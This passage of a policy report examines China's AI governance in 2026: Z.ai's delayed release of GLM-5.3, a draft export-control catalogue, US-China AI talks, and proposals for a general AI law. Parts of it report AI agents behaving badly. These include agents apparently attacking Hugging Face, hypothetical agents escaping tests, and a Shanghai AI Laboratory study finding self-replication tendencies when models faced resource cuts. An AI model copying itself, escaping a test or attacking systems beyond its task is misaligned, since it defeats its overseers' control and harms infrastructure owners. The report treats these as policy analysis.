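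An outside test from July suggests that Chinese models were still weak at the most dangerous step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The American and British institutes gave Kimi K3 41 ExploitBench tasks, and it never did this. The best American models, with their safeguards off, did it on an average of 20 tasks. The result is only partly reassuring, because GLM-5.3 was considerably stronger than Kimi K3 in Z.ai's tests.

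During the two weeks, Z.ai tested and strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. The company had set the length of the delay before the review began, so the review was probably meant more to give defenders time to prepare than to decide whether the model could be released. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

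In late August Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. By 22 September Xiaomi was comparing its newest open-weight model with the full GLM-5.3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). This suggests that Z.ai had released the full model's weights too.

Press reports describe the delay as Z.ai's own decision, and the company had reasons to make it. It had signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, and people who want to use it during the delay have to pay for the hosted version. But Z.ai depends on the CAC's approval for its public services, and it announced the delay less than two months after the State Council had called for testing. Most likely, its managers chose to wait without being asked, knowing what officials wanted. No rule required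 the delay, and a competitor with a similar model could have published it at once.

### The October export draft

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. China had already added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

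Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The table groups them, mainly following Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

| Subject | Export banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | None as such | Weights, source code and other core technology of frontier models |
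| Training data | Models offered as services after training on "core data" | The same for "important data" |
| Cyberattacks | Tools that write and disguise malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that finds software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive settings | Advanced planning, tool use and cooperation among agents |
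| Synthetic media | Detectors at least 95% accurate, used to deal with risks from cross-border transfers of Chinese network data | Detectors at least 98% accurate; advanced methods of hiding information in images and video |
| Chips and computing | None | Designs for advanced AI and memory chips; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
| Language | None | Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

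Core data is the most sensitive grade in Chinese data law, and important data is the grade below it. A model trained on either can come under the controls even if the data never leaves China. The draft exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the company meets further conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce the data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that limit would be 15 billion tokens.

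A model counts as a frontier model if it meets any one of three tests:

- **Compute.** Training took at least 10^26 FLOP, the figure also used in California's SB 53.
- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- **Ranking.** The model is among the world's top ten in a public evaluation at the time of export.

The compute test had no effect when the draft appeared. ChinaTalk (2026), citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models already met the size test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

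Many Chinese developers use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only a small part of the network for each token, so the size test can catch models that the compute test misses. For example, a model might have 2.5 trillion parameters, use 100 billion of them for each token, and be trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far below the compute limit even though the model is well over the size limit. A developer could still avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

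The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest. It can cover overall performance, specialised ability, number of uses, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name the organisations whose rankings count. A cheap model could need a licence because it is popular, as could a model that ranks among the world's ten safest. A model could also enter or leave the controls as competitors' releases changed the rankings.

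GLM-5.3, whose release worried its own developer, has 753 billion parameters, too few to meet the draft's size test, and its training compute was below 10^26 FLOP. The draft would therefore cover it only through a ranking or the separate entry on finding software flaws.

### Registration now, licences later

From 16 October until the revised catalogue applies, the announcement requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register first with the Commerce Ministry, including for exports already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases.

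ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a system, and suggests that the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. It links the foreign-control trigger to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. Officials had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, they could have objected on export-control grounds.

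The draft exempts AI technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. Companies that open-source a restricted technology could receive an automatic licence. A ministry spokesperson implied that these companies could export as soon as they had reported. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods have existed since 2004, and approval usually takes ten working days.

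The controls could extend to software that makes models run faster, because the draft lists inference acceleration among the core technologies of a frontier model. DeepSeek released such software, DeepInfer, four days after the announcement. It supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. If officials accept OpenRouter's list as a ranking, DeepInfer could have needed a licence under the draft.

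Comments closed on 15 November. Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which technologies and activities had to be registered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the additions as a proposal. The duty to register was therefore binding in early December, but the proposed bans and licences were not.

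### One model, four routes abroad

A Chinese company with a 2.5-trillion-parameter model trained without core or important data would need a licence to send the model's core technology abroad, because the model meets the size test. The company's obligations depend on how it reaches foreign customers.

A company can keep its model on servers in China and let foreign customers use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The Commerce Ministry has stated that this would fall outside the controls, as would access through an app or website. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that the exclusion does not cover technical documents or model files sent to customers along with the service. It is also unclear whether the exclusion would cover a model trained on core data, because such a model would be banned and the ministry described the exclusion as applying to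 restricted models.

**The company's own servers abroad.** To give customers in Brazil faster answers, the company copies the model's weights to a data centre it owns there. This would count as an export even though the technology stays within the company. The company could qualify for an automatic licence, but the draft doesn't specify how quickly the licence would be issued or whether a data centre owned jointly with a local partner would qualify. It is also unclear whether the company must register under the present rules. If a Brazilian subsidiary runs the model, the parent is probably licensing its technology for use abroad. If the parent runs it directly, none of the listed triggers for registration clearly applies.

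**Rented servers abroad.** If the company rents servers from a foreign cloud provider, it would still be exporting the model, but the ministry's example of an automatic licence covers only a model provider's own infrastructure. The company would therefore probably need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. The draft leaves unclear whether encryption, or a contract barring the cloud provider's staff from the weights, would change that. Chinese developers already use foreign clouds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the example of Z.ai, whose models are available on Amazon Web Services.

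The company might also face American restrictions. A rule of 16 November requires US chip suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The limit is roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights would fit in the memory of about 18 Nvidia H200 chips. A small service would therefore stay well below the limit, but a popular one might exceed it.

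**Open weights.** If the company publishes the weights, anyone abroad can download them. The exemption for public technology would not clearly cover the first publication, because the weights are not public until then, but an automatic licence could. It is less certain whether the company would have to register. An open licence allows foreigners to use the technology, which resembles one of the triggers for registration. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to open-sourcing. Once published, the weights would be exempt, but unpublished training code and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model) would still need a licence. A company with a large model nearly ready therefore has a reason to publish before the final catalogue appears.

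### Protecting technology or preventing misuse

The Commerce Ministry said the controls were for safety. Its spokesperson said they were meant to "prevent misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control, and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) put more weight on stopping the outflow of core technology.

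ChinaTalk considers the controls on frontier models, chips and computing clusters mainly a way to protect intellectual property, and those on training data, cyberattacks and minority languages mainly a matter of state security. The entries on agents and on detecting synthetic media fall between these two purposes. Xi Jinping connected the two in a 2020 speech, saying that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

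The frontier-model entry is much better suited to protecting technology than to preventing misuse. The ministry excludes API access, even though a hacker can use a model through an API without having its weights. The exemption for published technology makes sense if the aim is to guard secrets, but publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer. The exemption seems to cover even the banned items, so an attack tool would no longer be controlled once someone had published it.

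Other entries concern misuse, such as the ban on exporting tools that write malicious code. The biomedical part of the draft would also ban the export of techniques for *gain-of-function* work on pathogens, which changes a microbe's properties and can make it more dangerous.

The controls may also be meant to give China leverage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* argues that Chinese regulators are looking for new sources of pressure because other countries are trying to reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Colville thinks the immediate priority is to monitor open-source releases, but notes that officials could later use the same mechanism to delay or block them.

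### Whether an export rule can stop a dangerous release

Export controls apply only when technology leaves China. A company could offer the 2.5-trillion-parameter model to the Chinese public after the usual filing, which mainly tests what a chatbot writes, and a Chinese criminal could then use it for hacking as easily as a foreign one. The controls also would not cover a model that escapes from a test inside the company.

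Open weights are different because publishing them in China also publishes them everywhere else. A licence would be officials' last chance to stop a release, but an automatic licence granted on the day of the report would leave no time for tests. The ten working days usual for goods would be about as long as the pause Z.ai chose for itself. Officials could use that time for tests if they had specialists and a published standard for dangerous abilities. They would also need the power to refuse the licence, which the word "automatic" seems to rule out.

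In June the US government used export law as an emergency measure to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5, although critics doubted that access to a hosted model was an export. The Chinese ministry's draft controls exclude API access, which avoids that dispute and gives companies more certainty. However, the ministry could not use these controls to cut off foreign users of a hosted model that turned out to be dangerous.

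The draft could still improve safety indirectly. API access needs no licence, which gives companies a reason to keep their largest models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and withdraw a faulty version. The effect would be small if automatic licences are quick to obtain. AI Safety in China headlined its October issue on the controls "not the end of open weight".

### The dialogue with Washington

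China and the United States launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the State Council to AI.

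Neither quoted statement defines "incident", which could mean the theft of a model, a cyberattack by an agent that nobody controls, or a market crash. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also asked who would be at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, proposed that the two sides use the next round to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report.

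A channel like this would be most useful if agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the victim had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government might have been unable to explain the attack during those nine days. The channel therefore depends on each country requiring its developers to monitor their agents and report incidents quickly.

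Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Two days after the meeting, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

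## 2023 to 2026: Whether China should have one AI law and one regulator

As of late 2026, China has no general AI law to connect its separate rules on chatbots, AI companions, research ethics and exports. Legal scholars have been drafting one since 2023, but they disagree on whether it should create a single regulator.

### Two scholarly drafts

A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published a model law in August 2023, available in English from DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second group, centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), published a draft in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed strict duties for "critical AI" and lighter ones for other AI. Neither draft has legal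 force.

| | CASS model law, version 1.0 | CUPL-led draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, provision and use of AI in China, and activities abroad that affect China | Similar, but excludes scientific research, private use and free and open-source AI |
| Regulator | A National AI Office, with local counterparts | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a coordination mechanism |
| Control before launch | Permits for products and services on a "negative list", starting at the research stage; the rest file after launch | A risk assessment by the company or an outsider it hires; licences only where another law requires them |
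| Foundation models | Risk management, a supervisory body with mostly outside members, a yearly public report | Those above a certain level of compute, size and use count as critical AI |
| Liability | A developer or provider that breached its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault | A provider that breached its duties pays; for critical AI, the provider must prove it was not at fault |
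| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of yearly turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover |

Under the CASS draft, an applicant for a permit needs a company registered in mainland China, a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist safety staff and an emergency plan. The office could take about ten weeks to decide, including the initial document check and one extension. The company must apply again if technical improvements change the risks. A developer that released a stronger model every three months could therefore spend ten of every thirteen weeks waiting, and because the permit also covers research, the wait could delay training as well as the launch.

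The draft leaves the office to decide what goes on the list. The office would consider how important a system is to the economy and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered or stole it. These criteria suit a bank's fraud detector better than an agent that breaks out of a test on its own, because the agent's escape involves no attacker.

Under the CUPL-led draft, the developer or provider of critical AI must appoint a person responsible for safety, prepare an emergency plan and assess the system every year. Officials can inspect and test it at random. A separate article requires developers of "general AI" to align it with human values and report regular safety assessments to the authorities. The draft defines general AI as having broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in several fields, which could describe an ordinary chatbot.

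The drafts would treat the same frontier model differently. Suppose a company trains a very large model, lets its engineers use it for six months to find software flaws, and then publishes the weights under a free licence. If the CASS list included such models, the company would need a permit before it began training. Under the CUPL-led draft, the model could count as critical AI because of its size, but the company might argue that the six months of internal use were scientific research. The exclusion for open-source AI would apply once the weights were published, so the law's duties would end when the company could no longer withdraw the model.

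The exclusion protects universities and volunteers who share software. Both texts' lead drafters later became more cautious. According to AI Safety in China, in a 2025 article in *Science* written with other scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, they accepted that misuse of open models could create extreme risks and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

### Extreme risk enters the drafts

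In the spring of 2026 the CASS group outlined ten changes for version 4.0 of its model law. One would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. Another would extend these duties to agents. The group published only the outline that spring, so the proposed thresholds and penalties were not yet known.

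The CUPL group published an article rather than a new draft. The group argued that as AI becomes more capable, its risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They called for frontier safety standards, warning and emergency procedures, and rules on who is accountable for extreme harm.

AI Safety in China notes that many of CUPL's guest experts also helped write the CASS model law, and suggests that the two efforts are converging. Their published texts still differ on the regulator.

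### From a planned bill to one article

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred only to advancing "legislation for the sound development of AI". In its plan for that year, the Standing Committee asked departments to research and draft such legislation promptly but set no date for any debate.

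Zhang Linghan, who led the CUPL draft, argued in *Legal Daily* that the change did not make a law less urgent. She read the new wording as leaving room for a general law alongside laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors. She noted that the Stamp Tax Law had also disappeared from some yearly plans before the NPC passed it. Her example shows that a dropped bill can return, but it does not account for the bills that never did.

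Some NPC deputies were also pressing for a law. Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several colleagues proposed one at the 2025 session. They argued that the existing data laws each cover a single element of AI, and that local regulations rank too low to deal with systems used across the country. Their proposal has four levels of risk that closely resemble the EU's. Geopolitechs (2025), which describes both Quan's proposal and Zhang's article, considers it very unlikely that the NPC will adopt a framework like the EU's, and predicts something between one comprehensive law and the present mix of rules.

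In October 2025 the Standing Committee instead added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, in the first revision since that law took effect in 2017. The article makes general commitments on research, ethics and safety oversight. It also commits the state to supporting the supply of data and computing power and promoting the use of AI in managing cybersecurity. It creates no regulator, licence or fine, and does not mention people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks.

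Article 20 could still serve as a legal basis for ministry rules, because the CAC can now cite a statute that mentions AI safety oversight. But the article describes what the state should do, so it would be weak support for a rule forbidding companies to train models without permission.

### The announcement of November 2026

Officials began to promise a law again in the summer of 2026. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), included faster AI legislation in the agency's plans for the industry, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). On 31 July the NDRC's spokesman referred to an "AI Law" by name, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported.

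Wang gave the fullest description at a briefing on 3 November. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report, the plans included:

- legislation to support data, computing power and algorithms, and to govern important uses of AI;
- safety standards and ethics guidelines for the whole life of a system, from development to operation;
- regular reviews, so that officials can change provisions that no longer fit;
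- transition periods and guidance for companies;
- a regulatory sandbox for each sector, where companies can experiment and correct mistakes.

Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Existing rules require some reports, such as those on illegal output from a public chatbot. A general duty would add most if it covered accidents during a company's own tests, because the government could then learn of an escaped agent before the victim's government reported it. The published accounts do not specify whether the duty would cover such accidents.

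They also did not make clear whether China would have one law or several. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) used the words "foundational" and "comprehensive", which suggest a single general statute. But the NDRC could also carry out Wang's list through separate laws on data and computing power, with standards for the rest. Caixin's coverage also mentions a "Zhejiang University version" of the AI law, so another scholarly draft seems to have been circulating by then.

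The NDRC's involvement matters because the agency plans the economy. At the same briefing, Wang promised to expand the use of AI in factories, mines and hospitals and to monitor job losses, according to IT Home. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing Bloomberg, interpreted the announcement as an attempt to balance growth against the danger that AI escapes control or helps attackers.

The accounts of the briefing give no date for a bill. Three days after the briefing, the NPC Standing Committee closed a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It did ratify an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025.

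On 26 November the National Data Administration, which the NDRC oversees, published draft opinions on data for AI. They contain twelve measures, including the use of property rights in data when companies train models. According to the Hong Kong news agency etnet, a company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could also cite this as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability for its model's output. The Hangzhou Internet Court had used similar reasoning about fault. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) gives the comment period as 26 November to 6 December. Because the measures are opinions, they would guide officials but not bind companies.

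### The case for many small rules

The strongest argument for China's present method is speed. Its rules on AI companions took effect seven months after the first draft, while most of the EU's high-risk duties will start more than six years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Act covers far more and its bans took effect earlier, but a country that waited for a comprehensive law would have had no rules for chatbots in 2023.

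Small rules also let regulators correct mistakes with little effort. The 2025 labelling standard, for example, filled a gap in the deep synthesis provisions without reopening the rules on chatbots. Local governments also experiment with AI laws. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a magazine published by Xinhua, described local AI legislation as scouting the way for future safety rules. Sector laws can cover AI too. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee reviewed in August, has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

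However, officials learn only about the systems that rules cover. The CAC has learned a great deal about public chatbots from filings, but almost nothing about models that companies use only internally. More rules triggered by public use would not close this gap.

### The case for one law

A company may have to complete many separate procedures for one product. If it offers an AI companion that runs on its own model and also books travel, it has to file the model with the CAC, enter its algorithm in the older register, label the output and, once it has a million users, complete another safety assessment. It also needs an ethics committee under the MIIT-led measures, and it may have to register with the Commerce Ministry if it licenses the technology abroad. None of these procedures includes a test of whether the model could help someone break into a power station.

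A general law could close that gap, but it would simplify the procedures only if legislators repealed or merged the old ones. Otherwise the company would have to complete another set of forms. In the *Science* article, the lead drafters argued for harmonising and simplifying the existing rules, possibly through a consolidated law, which is a more useful aim than adding another law.

A law's rank affects the penalties it can set. The algorithm provisions of 2022 allow a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, the CASS draft would allow a fine of up to 400 million yuan and the CUPL-led draft up to 500 million yuan. Defenders of the present system can answer that regulators hardly need large fines when they can suspend a service and, in practice, withhold clearance to launch one.

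That answer shows that the rules' weak legal rank has not stopped officials from acting on AI services offered to the public. It is less convincing for companies, because a power that rests on practice has no clear limits. A statute could state when officials may block a model, how long they may take and what reasons they must give. It could also let them regulate frontier models in development, which the 2023 measures exempt and which a ministry would need a firmer legal basis to cover.

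### Expertise without authority

Supporters of a single regulator can point to the "expertise-authority gap" that Asia Society sees between China's testers and its regulators. A study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory illustrates this gap. Its researchers put 21 language models in situations that might lead an agent to copy itself, such as a sudden overload or a cut in its computing resources. They recorded whether the agent decided it needed to act, formed the intention to copy itself, made a working copy and checked the result. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China.

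The laboratory can publish that result and advise the government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one of the models. The CAC can withhold a filing number, but the test it relies on checks a chatbot's answers against 31 content risks, which do not include self-replication. To use the laboratory's result, the CAC would have to interpret an experiment outside its usual work and find a legal ground for refusing the number.

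A National AI Office could put both abilities in one body, as the EU has tried to do with its AI Office. A law can transfer authority immediately, but training testers takes years, and many of China's already work at the laboratory, at CAICT or in companies. The office would have to hire them away or commission their work.

The CASS draft would also make the office responsible for both the development and management of AI. A national digital plan aims to raise the adoption of agents and smart devices from 40 percent in 2025 to more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. An office that had to meet this target would be under pressure to approve agents it had doubts about. MIIT already has the same conflict, but under the present division of work the CAC can at least disagree.

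The CUPL-led draft would leave authority with existing departments and give them expert support. Departments could commission outside bodies to certify and audit critical AI, a national platform would provide common tests, and a committee of experts would advise. This could start sooner than a new office, provided that the law required departments to consider the test results and explain any decision to ignore them, which the current draft does not do. The coordination mechanism might also struggle to settle disputes between ministries that want different things from the industry.

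In early 2026, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, proposed a narrower remedy, a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would jointly assess open-source models and sort them by capability and by how widely they could spread. They did not think such models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could change that quickly. A few months later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and no public body was responsible for deciding whether that was long enough.

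A short law could give that job to an existing agency, require the agency to use the testing institutes' results, and require frontier developers to report before release and after accidents. China could keep its small rules for everything else. The arguments for one law are stronger than the arguments for one regulator, because most of the gaps come from missing duties and powers that a law could assign without creating a new office.
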